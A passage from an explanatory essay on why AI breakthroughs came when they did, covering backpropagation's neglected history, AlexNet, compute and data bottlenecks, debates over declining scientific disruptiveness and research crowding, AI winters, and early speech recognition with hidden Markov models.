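So technical failure had started the retreat from neural networks, and the book came at the end of it. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert himself wrote of the "fairytale" quality of the standard history. But the book probably did make it harder for neural networks to recover. Olazaran argued in a later paper that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks were a dead end, took hold because it helped legitimize the rival approach, symbolic AI, whose researchers by then controlled the field's money and positions.

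### Backpropagation, several times over

Backpropagation supplies the missing rule. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer feeds two outputs through weights of 0.5 and −1. On some example, the first output should have been 0.3 higher and the second 0.1 lower. A stronger signal from the middle neuron would move both in the right direction. To measure how much it would help, the method multiplies each error by the weight it travels back through and adds the results, which gives (0.5 × 0.3) + (−1 × −0.1) = 0.25. It then multiplies this by the slope of the neuron's response, which is how much its signal changes when its total changes a little. If the slope is 0.2, the result is 0.05. Training uses this number as the middle neuron's error to correct the weights that lead into it, then repeats the calculation one layer further back.

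Part of the difficulty in the 1960s was that artificial neurons were switches, either on or off. A small change in a neuron's total input usually left its output unchanged, so the slope was zero. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the switch with a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope is never zero.

Several researchers had found versions of backpropagation before Rumelhart's group published its work in 1986. Engineers had used very similar mathematics to control machines since the 1950s or 1960s. Paul Werbos worked out a version for neural networks as a doctoral student at Harvard, and told Olazaran he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Werbos said that Minsky wasn't interested and that his thesis committee thought the idea too slight for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis instead.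 David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each published something similar in 1985. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after his own group's work came out.

The best evidence that neglect delayed progress is that a method researchers had wanted since about 1960 existed by 1974 but did not become widely known until 1986. Minsky, who remembered the meeting, gave technical reasons for his lack of interest. He thought the method would get stuck on mediocre solutions and would need perhaps 100,000 repetitions, on computers that may have been too slow and expensive. Papert disagreed about the computers. He said that the small experiments of 1986 could have run in 1970 "with ease", but he doubted that anything learned from problems that small would hold for large ones.

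### A digit reader that banks used

The first convincing demonstration on a practical task came soon afterwards. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989) described a network trained at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read digits from zip codes on US mail. It misread 1 percent of the digits when allowed to decline to answer on about 9 percent.

Their network was convolutional: it slid one small set of weights across the whole image to detect the same feature everywhere. Once it had learned to detect a stroke on the left, it could detect that stroke just as easily on the right, which Rosenblatt's machine could not do. Sharing weights also left fewer of them to train. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of course materials, points out that backpropagation set all of the weights, whereas people had tuned some by hand in earlier networks.

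US banks adopted the technique to read checks. In 1998, LeCun and his colleagues reported that a commercial system was reading several million checks a day. The technique had gone from demonstration to large-scale product in less than ten years, so some neural networks were working well before 2012. But reading digits was an unusually good first task. The images were tiny, there were only ten possible answers, the Postal Service could supply labeled examples, and a clerk could handle whatever the machine rejected.

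Few other tasks were so convenient, and by the 1990s neural networks were out of fashion among academics. Many researchers preferred methods such as the support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes of examples. It was easier to analyze than a neural network and often did as well or better on the small datasets of the time. Neural networks were also slow to train. In 1993, testing a new design on 60,000 digits could take Bell Labs three weeks.

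### What AlexNet reused and what it changed

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet, the dataset used to train AlexNet. Her team found candidate pictures through image search engines and paid thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. Neither image search engines nor Mechanical Turk existed in 1989. From 2010, the team ran a yearly contest to sort more than a million pictures into 1,000 categories.

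The chips were first made for video games. Drawing a game's images and running a neural network both require doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which a graphics processing unit (GPU) does much faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, which makes GPUs, released CUDA, a system that let programmers use them for other work. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, used CUDA to write AlexNet.

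Krizhevsky, Hinton and their colleague Ilya Sutskever kept the convolutional design and backpropagation. Their network had 60 million weights, compared with about 10,000 in one of LeCun's 1989 digit readers. They replaced the S-shaped curve with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and they used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Training took five or six days on two gaming GPUs.

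Almost all of the contest's other entrants used neural networks the following year, according to IEEE Spectrum, and by 2017 many had error rates of about 5 percent, compared with AlexNet's 15 percent.

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, gives most of the credit for neural networks' success to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and pictures easy to find online, rather than to any one idea. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he writes that LeCun would have found AlexNet's design and training method very familiar in 1989, and he describes what Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did as "final assembly".

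### Retraining the 1989 network

In 2022 Karpathy ran an experiment that helps separate the explanations. He rebuilt one of LeCun's 1989 digit-reading networks, which had 9,760 weights, and then improved it with what researchers had learned in the following 33 years. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original, which took three days on a Sun workstation. The original images seem to have been lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size.

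In the table, each change down to dropout and ReLU builds on the row above it.

| Version of the network | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern measure of error during training | 7,291 | 87 |
| Newer rule for updating the weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| Slightly shifted copies of the images, longer training | 7,291 | 43 |
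| Dropout and ReLU, still longer training | 7,291 | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with more data and no modern tricks | 50,000 | 54 |
| More data and all the modern tricks | 50,000 | 24 |

The tricks removed 61 percent of the copy's mistakes, and seven times as much data removed 34 percent. On this small task, missing know-how was therefore a bigger handicap than missing data. The comparison probably overstates the tricks' benefit a little, since Karpathy appears to have judged each change by its results on the same test images. He could also draw on three decades of other people's failures to choose which tricks to try.

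Both improvements required more computation. Karpathy estimated that the tricks would have stretched training in 1989 from three days to almost twelve. The larger dataset would have added much more time. The original network was trained on 167,693 images, counting repeats, whereas 100 passes through 50,000 images makes 5 million, about 30 times as many. At the workstation's speed, one run would have taken three months, and researchers need many runs to find out what works. Karpathy concluded that a visitor from 2022 would have made a few quick gains in 1989 and then needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

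### How much compute was enough?

This experiment also provides a check on Papert's remark about 1970. Karpathy's network does about 64,000 multiplications, and as many additions, for each image. Correcting the weights roughly triples the work, so training over 167,693 images takes about 64 billion operations. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer in the world for most of the 1960s, could do up to about 3 million operations a second, so at full speed it could have trained the digit reader in around six hours.

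So Papert was right that computers could already train small networks. Progress was held back mainly by the lack of a training method until 1974, and then by people ignoring that method until 1986. Using it might still have been impractical, because the CDC 6600 cost more than $2 million and few laboratories could have spared one for an idea that most experts thought hopeless.

TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to play excellent backgammon around 1992, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. A CDC 6600 computer would have needed eleven weeks to do this. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that $10,000 of hardware could have done it in about a day in 1970, but the calculation assumes that a million operations a second cost one dollar then. At the CDC 6600's price, that speed cost closer to $800,000. A computer engineer in the same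 discussion adds that a network has to fetch all its weights to produce each answer. This made networks a poor fit for early computers, which saved money by running small programs over a lot of stored data.

Training AlexNet on photographs took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures at roughly 4.3 billion operations per picture. That is about 7 million times the compute used for the 1989 digit reader. The Sun workstation would have needed almost 60,000 years at the speed it achieved on digits. Of the explanations for the delay after 1986, lack of compute involves the largest numerical gap.

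In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that the kind of computer mattered as well as its speed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of its merits. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel and work through instructions more or less in sequence, so they are poorly suited to multiplying the large tables of numbers in a neural network. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 system that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

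Researchers had recognized the problem long before. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several groups built specialized chips for neural networks, but each new version cost too much and there was no mass market to fund the next one. Video gamers eventually created a mass market for graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks. The software of the time was also better suited to competing approaches. Most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, languages designed for manipulating symbols, and good tools for neural networks became common only in the 2000s. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in the field.

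Hooker's argument explains the timing well, but "lottery" may overstate the role of luck. By her own figures, ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. If that had continued, they would eventually have become fast enough for neural networks without GPUs. She accepts that it is hard to know how well an idea would have worked on other machines. Her argument also implies, as *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out, that chips built around transformers may now be holding back model designs that would do better on different hardware.

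### Was data the real bottleneck?

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that data mattered more than algorithms. He examined how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six celebrated advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
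| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

When the breakthroughs came, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that useful algorithms often go unnoticed in old papers until someone assembles the right data, and that deliberately building datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster.

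Six cases are very few, and he chose them knowing how each had turned out. The table includes no large dataset that led nowhere, and no advance that came soon after a new algorithm. The first row is also wrong, or at least badly described. Its dataset consisted of people reading newspaper articles and other texts aloud, which is much easier to recognize than spontaneous speech. Speech researchers surveyed in 1997 still thought far more modest achievements were years away. Removing the row hardly changes the averages, which become 19.8 and 2.6 years, but a mistake that large raises doubts about how carefully he chose the others.

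The numbers in the last column are low partly by definition. No program could approach human accuracy on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, and the Atari games were both the training material and the test. People also tend to build a dataset when a problem begins to look solvable, so a new dataset may be as much a sign that an advance is near as a cause of it.

The table leaves out compute. Deep Blue owed much of its strength to custom chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, and less to its library of grandmasters' games. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, seven years before GoogLeNet, so a hardware column would also show a fairly short gap in that row. This method makes whatever arrived last look like the bottleneck, and by 2012 the image data and the graphics chips had arrived at nearly the same time.

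His guess about the future is a fairer test of his claim. His latest example was from 2015, and he thought then that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough to pass standardized human exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models now pass such exams, and they did need enormous amounts of text. But they also rely on the transformer, which nobody had invented yet, and on far more compute than anyone used in 2015, so he was wrong to think that the algorithms and hardware were already in place.

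### Could one paper have saved decades?

Bram Cohen, the programmer who invented the file-sharing system BitTorrent, blames the delay on a missing technique. In *There's Only One Idea In AI*, he imagines a 1995 paper advising researchers to stack many layers and use ReLU in each. He thinks it would have advanced the field by decades.

ReLU helps keep the error signal from shrinking as it passes back through the network. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by a slope at every layer, and the slope of the standard S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25. Unless large weights make up for it, ten layers shrink the signal at least a millionfold, and the early layers learn almost nothing. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive total, so the signal can pass back through those neurons at full strength. The weights still need suitable starting values, since ten layers that each halve the signal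 would shrink it about a thousandfold even with ReLU, but a paper in 1995 could have explained that too.

It is much less clear that anyone would have noticed. Kunihiko Fukushima, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, had used ReLU in 1969. When Karpathy put ReLU into the 1989 digit reader without his other changes, it made no substantial difference, because a network with so few layers hardly has the problem that ReLU solves. Cohen himself says that his imaginary authors could only have shown that their method worked on simple problems. Other methods already handled those, so readers would have had little reason to switch.

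To show more, researchers would have needed a network closer in size to AlexNet. Even at 100 million operations a second, a generous estimate, a fast workstation of 1995 would have taken about 150 years to train AlexNet. The fastest supercomputer of that year could have done it in about a month, but researchers would have needed its owners' permission. Somebody would also have had to collect and label a million digital photographs first, when few people owned a digital camera.

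Better know-how would probably have saved years rather than decades, mostly near the end. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by 2004. According to cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, Dan Cireşan and colleagues used a GPU in 2010 to train a plain network, with about 12 million weights and no convolution, on heavily distorted copies of handwritten digits. It got only 35 of 10,000 test digits wrong. This required no new training method, and a less skeptical field might well have tried it a few years sooner. Less time could have been saved on photographs, because the first ImageNet contest took place in 2010 and AlexNet won the third.

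Neglect may also have delayed progress indirectly. If more people had believed in neural networks in the 1990s, someone might have paid for a large collection of labeled pictures or continued one of the specialized chip projects. Karpathy asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and struggled to name any single thing. His best suggestion was more support for the large organizations that gradually improve everyone's chips and software.

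## Does the way research is organised make breakthroughs rarer?

Breakthroughs may be rare partly because of how researchers divide their attention. Backpropagation existed for twelve years before most researchers noticed it, and neural networks fell out of fashion again in the 1990s. The usual alternative explanation is that ideas get harder to find because people make the easy discoveries first. A field that is running short of easy ideas needs more researchers just to keep up its pace. But if everyone crowds onto the winning method and neglects its possible successors, extra researchers will help little unless some of them work on other methods.

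### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. By the time of the study, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed, on average, less than one-eighteenth as much. The study also found falling productivity in every other industry it examined. For research as a whole, Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that productivity halves about every thirteen years, so the number of researchers has to grow by 5.5 percent a year to keep growth steady.

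AI research has grown much faster than that. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received 489 papers in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, according to Huang's *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). If better methods saved about the same fraction of compute each year, productivity per submitted paper fell by a factor of about 24 in eight years. Submissions exaggerate the growth in researchers, because the conference also became more popular. But even a much smaller fall could mean either that the remaining ideas were harder to find or that the newcomers were all looking in the same places.

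Falling research productivity doesn't have to make breakthroughs rarer. Chip density kept doubling for decades because companies hired more and more people to work on it.

### A disputed measure of disruption

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure how often research breaks with the past. They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite the paper without citing the work it built on. To calculate a paper's CD index, they use citations from the five years after publication. They take the number of later papers that cite only that paper, subtract the number that cite both it and its references, and divide by the number that cite either. If six later papers cite only the original paper, three cite both and one cites only the references, the score is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3. The scale runs from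 −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62.

The average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010. For computer and communications patents it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive works per year barely changed, but they made up a shrinking share of a much larger literature. Park and colleagues doubted that a shortage of easy ideas caused the decline, because different fields would be unlikely to run out of them at similar rates. They linked it to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, which is closer to the crowding explanation.

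A measurement error could also produce similar declines in every field. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noticed that a paper with no recorded references gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Because of a software bug, Park and colleagues' charts left out about 970,000 papers with a perfect score, although their averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with a perfect score and no recorded references, and found that 93 had references the database had missed. Entries without references are more common for older papers. When Holst and colleagues excluded the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. The averages fell in nearly the same way even when they randomly shuffled which works cited which.

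Nature published a version of this critique on August 12, 2026, together with a reply. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, his team reran the analysis with the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a decline, as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books.

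The Nobel comparison may be weaker evidence than it seems, since two of the three Nobel-winning papers that Park and colleagues used as examples in 2023 scored below zero. The effect may also be small. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), an earlier version of the team's reply, includes a table that allows for missing references. In it, papers from 1969 scored only about 0.013 lower than those from the start of the period, although the original decline was steepest in those early decades. Having no recorded references, by comparison, raised a paper's score by 0.69.

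A second objection is that the growth of science lowers the score even if nothing about the research has changed. As authors publish more papers with longer reference lists, a later paper becomes more likely to cite both a study and something the study cited, which reduces the study's score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli found in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that this growth pushes the index down over time. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park's team objects that this work covers only 1995 to 2015, after the steepest part of the decline.

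Park's team can cite many other studies in its support. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory that Park and his co-authors helped write, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. A few don't use citations and instead compare, for example, the wording of patents or the features of new car models. But twenty of the 105 use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and several more use one derived from it, so a flaw in its records could affect many of the studies. Curry and Waltman, who took no side, wrote in *Disruption eruption* (2026) that the exchange in *Nature* had not settled the debate.

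The results for AI conflict. The inventory includes one study in which AI papers became more disruptive after 2014 and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over two decades. Huang used a different measure, based on longer chains of citations, and found almost no trend in ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. The measured decline across science is weak evidence that breakthroughs are becoming rarer, and there may be no decline in AI.

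### Crowding after the transformer

Lu and colleagues looked for crowding directly, in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, to measure how unevenly each year's papers covered them. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears in equally many papers and near 1 if a few keywords account for almost all appearances. It stayed at about 0.26 for decades, began to rise in 2017 and reached 0.33 within eight years. If there were only two keywords, this would be a change from a 76–24 split to an 83–17 split, which is noticeable but leaves plenty of room for other topics.

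Researchers also changed fields. Lu and colleagues assigned each author to AI, systems or theory each year, based on where most of the author's papers fell. Of the 918,862 moves they recorded, 53.81 percent ended in AI. That share is unsurprising for a field that already produced 40 percent of computer science papers in 2017 and more than 55 percent in 2025, but it does imply a net flow into AI. Even if every other move had been out of AI, arrivals would have exceeded departures by about 70,000.

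However, the AI category is broad enough to include fuzzy logic, route planning for robots and even QR codes. A database researcher who switched to any of these would count as moving into AI, as would someone trying to replace the transformer, though neither would have joined the crowd of researchers building on it. Lu and colleagues' description of the typical mover as mid-career also seems doubtful. Their age variable counts years since a researcher's first paper, and the chance of moving peaks at 31.8, which would put the peak among people in their fifties.

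Their third sign of strain is a fall in peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgments. Across 73,089 reviews, it dropped from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rush into AI brought in inexperienced reviewers and made it harder to match papers with experts. Part of the fall may come from a change in the sample, which includes only ICLR in the early years and adds most of the other conferences in 2023 or later. However, confidence fell at both AI and non-AI venues.

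Less confident reviewers wouldn't necessarily favor the dominant method. If acceptance is becoming a coin flip, as Lu and colleagues put it, an unusual paper has about the same chance as a fashionable one. Consistent with this, Huang found that ICLR review scores had almost no correlation with how much a paper later redirected research, and that accepted and rejected papers were equally disruptive on average. Reviewers don't seem to have been suppressing disruptive work, though they couldn't identify it either. However, Huang's citation data is missing most of the rejected papers that nobody posted elsewhere.

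### Counting ideas by counting nouns

Lu and colleagues' boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas that the next one would have to come from. To test it, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it "dies" if it isn't stable for three years in a row. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time.

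Lu and colleagues then fitted a growth curve from ecology to the number of living nouns. In this curve, a population levels off at the largest size its environment can support. The number of living nouns fell slightly below this ceiling after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer. It has begun to bend downward again since language models took off, though they say this period is too short for a definite conclusion.

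New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were almost certainly common in computing papers long before 2017, so the central idea of the period may not be counted as new. A product name counts as much as a new theory, and a renamed idea looks like one idea disappearing and another replacing it. The ten-paper threshold also gets easier to reach as the field grows, whether or not its ideas become more varied. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, which helps with the problem of old words but not with the others.

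The ceilings are even less reliable. The curve for each period has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly values, so that period's curve could fit almost any pattern. The latest downturn may partly reflect missing papers, since the data come from December 2025 and a noun counts only if it appears again the following year.

One would also expect any successful method to produce a burst of new words followed by a decline, because researchers name its parts and then reuse the names. The decline doesn't show that they have exhausted the ideas needed for a different method.

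The timing also doesn't show that the transformer caused the crowding. Keyword inequality began rising in the year the transformer was published, before most researchers could have switched to it, though the date is imprecise because Lu and colleagues smoothed their curves over three years. AlexNet caused no such rise, even though it was the larger breakthrough on the strict count. Investment, free software and better chips were also attracting people to AI in the same years. To show that crowding delays breakthroughs, researchers would need to compare many crowded and uncrowded fields and see which later produced more breakthroughs.

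Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other molecules. They found similar cycles after a major advance in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts proteins' shapes. But AlphaFold also revived research on proteins whose structures nobody had been able to work out, so a breakthrough can bring researchers back to neglected topics as well as draw them away from others.

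### What the AI winters cut

Funding cuts can also narrow a field. *Deep Learning* (Richbourg, 2018) describes two "AI winters", periods when governments and companies withdrew money after promising systems failed on wider problems. The first began in the 1970s. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed British AI research and concluded that it had achieved very little and that older disciplines deserved the credit for much of what had worked. On technical grounds, he objected mainly that programs that could solve toy problems were overwhelmed by the number of possibilities in real ones. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA reduced its support for AI after years of missed goals. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after the critical ALPAC report of 1966.

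The second AI winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of the most successful, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, grew to more than 6,200 rules and became extremely hard to change. In the late 1980s the US government cut back new spending on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which had raised hopes of autonomous military vehicles, and Japan dropped the AI goals from its national computing project. Companies that built special computers for AI went out of business. Submissions to the main American AI conference fell from almost 900 in 1990 to just over 300 in 1997.

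Neither round of cuts fell mainly on neural networks. Most of the American groups working on them had given up before the first winter, and DARPA had mostly funded symbolic AI. The second winter hit expert systems while neural networks were recovering, and LeCun's digit reader went from the laboratory to the banks during these years. Richbourg notes that researchers began to call their work "machine learning" or "neural networks" to avoid the term AI, so relabelling probably explains part of the fall in conference submissions.

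The funding cuts of the AI winters may have done indirect harm, since a better-funded field might have explored Werbos's method in 1974. But symbolic AI already dominated funding before the first winter, and after 1986 the biggest shortage was of computing power. There is no direct evidence that either winter delayed neural networks by much, and the earlier concentration on symbolic AI is a more likely cause of delay.

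*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which too much investment in a technology leads to chaotic booms and busts. The model describes how another AI winter could happen, but it is not evidence that one is coming. If one did come, a field that had invested only in transformers would have little to fall back on. When expert systems failed, neural networks were available because a few people had kept working on them.

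### Research freedom and the case for concentration

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, argues that its success has stifled the research freedom that made it possible. Sakana AI (2026), the Japanese company where he is now chief technology officer, repeated his argument when it announced a group for speculative research in September 2026. It argues that the standard components of AI systems work so well that researchers can keep making progress by adjusting them. A fundamentally different design would probably perform worse at first, so researchers under pressure to improve benchmark scores cannot risk trying one. The transformer's history lends this some support, since its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small experiments and grew with compute.

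Sakana AI has an interest in this argument because it is promoting its own group. One of the group's projects trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, but nothing the group has announced has displaced the standard methods. The transformer came from a large company when the LSTM dominated machine translation, so an established method doesn't always prevent people from finding its replacement.

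Moving into industry may reduce this freedom. In a study of 143,000 AI researchers, included in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, researchers' papers became less novel and less disruptive the longer they worked in companies. Companies may steer people toward safer work. But they also keep some of their best work secret, so the decline may partly reflect breakthroughs that were never published and couldn't be cited.

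Lu and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that concentration can be efficient. When most researchers use the same design, they can share chips, software and any improvements they find. The historical record is also some evidence against the idea that crowding prevents breakthroughs. On the loose count, training on human ratings and reasoning models both arrived in the seven years after 2017, whereas the much less crowded field before 2012 went 26 years without a comparable event.

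Lu and colleagues reply that a field can make the most of its current method and still preserve enough variety to find the next one. The recent record doesn't refute this, because both of the later advances were built on transformers. They show that a large number of researchers can quickly extend a successful method, but they don't show that those researchers can replace it. On the strict count, there has been no breakthrough since 2012, even though the number of researchers has grown enormously.

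That growth also makes shares alone a misleading measure of variety. If only 5 percent of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2025 had explored alternatives to the dominant methods, that would still have been about 580 papers, more than the conference received in total in 2017. The number of people working on unfashionable ideas can increase even as attention becomes more concentrated, and the Gini coefficient would not show that increase.

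## Why did speech recognition take half a century to reach ordinary users?

In 1952, engineers at Bell Laboratories demonstrated a machine that could recognize spoken digits. Consumers could buy dictation software from 1990, but Awni Hannun writes in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010, almost sixty years after the Bell demonstration. Early systems worked only with a known speaker, a small vocabulary, words spoken separately or a quiet room. Error rates rose whenever researchers dropped one of these restrictions, and ordinary users needed a nearly free product with almost none of them.

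### Ten digits in one voice

Biddulph, Balashek and Davis (1952), in *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits*, reported that the Bell Labs machine got 97 to 99 percent of digits right when one person spoke them. Its circuits split the sound into frequencies below and above 900 cycles a second and tracked the dominant frequency in each band. The two frequencies, plotted against each other, trace a different path for each digit. The machine compared the path of an incoming word with ten stored ones and chose the closest, a method called template matching. The stored paths came from one voice, so engineers had to readjust the circuits for every new speaker.

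The machine filled a six-foot rack with vacuum tubes, according to IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021), slides from a talk on the industry's history. At 97 percent accuracy per digit, it would have got a seven-digit phone number right only about 80 percent of the time. A telephone dial was cheaper and more reliable.

Simple templates also became harder to tell apart as vocabularies grew. IBM's Shoebox, shown at the 1962 Seattle World's Fair, recognized 16 words by reducing each to a sequence of high, medium and low sounds. A sequence of three such labels has only 27 possible combinations, so many words in a large vocabulary would share the same one.

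By 1969 a program could recognize about 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy. That year John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, argued in a published letter that general-purpose recognition was far off and that special-purpose recognition was too limited to be worth much. According to Sadaoki Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

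Pierce's best argument was that people hear much less than they think they do. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because the native speaker guesses the missing parts. Pierce concluded that a general recognizer would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He was right that sound alone isn't enough, but he underestimated how much of the missing knowledge a machine could get by counting which words tend to follow which.

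### Harpy meets its targets

In 1971 the US Department of Defense began a five-year, $15 million program with unusually specific goals. According to Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a system had to understand many speakers who used a 1,000-word vocabulary and didn't pause between words. It had to understand more than 90 percent of sentences, using about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

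Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system called Harpy in September 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, interpreted 95 percent of sentences correctly and needed about a tenth of the permitted computation. IEEE lists scores of 74, 44 and 24 percent for three rival systems, and two other groups didn't finish.

Harpy technically met its goal, but it took about 80 seconds to process one second of speech, which was too slow for conversation. The planners had assumed a computer that could execute 100 million instructions a second. Harpy needed roughly 30 million instructions for each second of speech, so its computer was executing fewer than 400,000 a second.

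Harpy also relied on a fixed grammar. Its designers compiled every permitted sentence into a network of paths, so the recognizer only had to choose among the few words that could come next. *Personal LLM Agents* (2024), a survey of digital assistants, equates Harpy's vocabulary with the proficiency of a three-year-old, but a three-year-old can also understand strangers and sentences that nobody has listed in advance.

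Harpy made more errors on strings of digits when the restrictions were loosened. It got 2 percent of the digits wrong when it had templates of the speaker's own voice. With general templates and 20 speakers, half of them new to the system, the error rate was 7 percent. Over a telephone, it reached 11 percent.

The method that eventually replaced Harpy's was already two years old. In 1974 James Baker, also at Carnegie Mellon, had demonstrated Dragon, the first connected-speech system to use a Markov model. Across a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for the group's earlier system, but it ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy kept Dragon's network of sentences but dropped the probabilities of moving from one step to the next, which made sense given how slow computers were.

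### How a hidden Markov recognizer works

Hidden Markov models became the dominant method in speech recognition in the 1980s, and the deep-network recognizers that reached the public in 2012 still used them. A hidden Markov recognizer takes a short slice of sound every hundredth of a second and turns it into a list of numbers that describe its frequencies. It treats each word as a chain of states, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound. The model is called hidden because the recognizer has to infer the states from the sound.

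Take the word "no", with one state for the *n* and one for the *o*, and a recording only three slices long. The speaker starts in the *n* state. Before each new slice, the speaker stays there with probability 0.6 or moves on to the *o* with probability 0.4, and after reaching the *o* stays there until the end of the word. The recognizer also has a score for how well each slice fits each state:

| Slice | Fit with *n* | Fit with *o* |
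|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The path *n*, *o*, *o* scores 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.144. The path *n*, *n*, *o* scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.052, so the recognizer chooses the first. If someone drew out the *n*, more slices would match it and the best path would stay on *n* longer. So one model can handle both fast and slow speech, unlike a template with fixed timing.

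The scores in the table come from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the range of sounds that belong to a state by adding up many bell-shaped curves. Large systems also used different states for the same sound depending on the sounds next to it, because the *t* in "tea" differs from the *t* in "tree". A system Microsoft used as a baseline around 2011 had 9,304 states, with 40 curves each.

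A separate language model estimates how likely each word is, usually from the two words before it. Suppose the sounds fit "wreck a nice beach" 1.5 times as well as "recognize speech", but the language model makes "recognize speech" 100 times as probable. The recognizer multiplies the two scores for each phrase, so "recognize speech" comes out about 67 times as likely. This is a crude version of the guessing that Pierce thought would take human intelligence.

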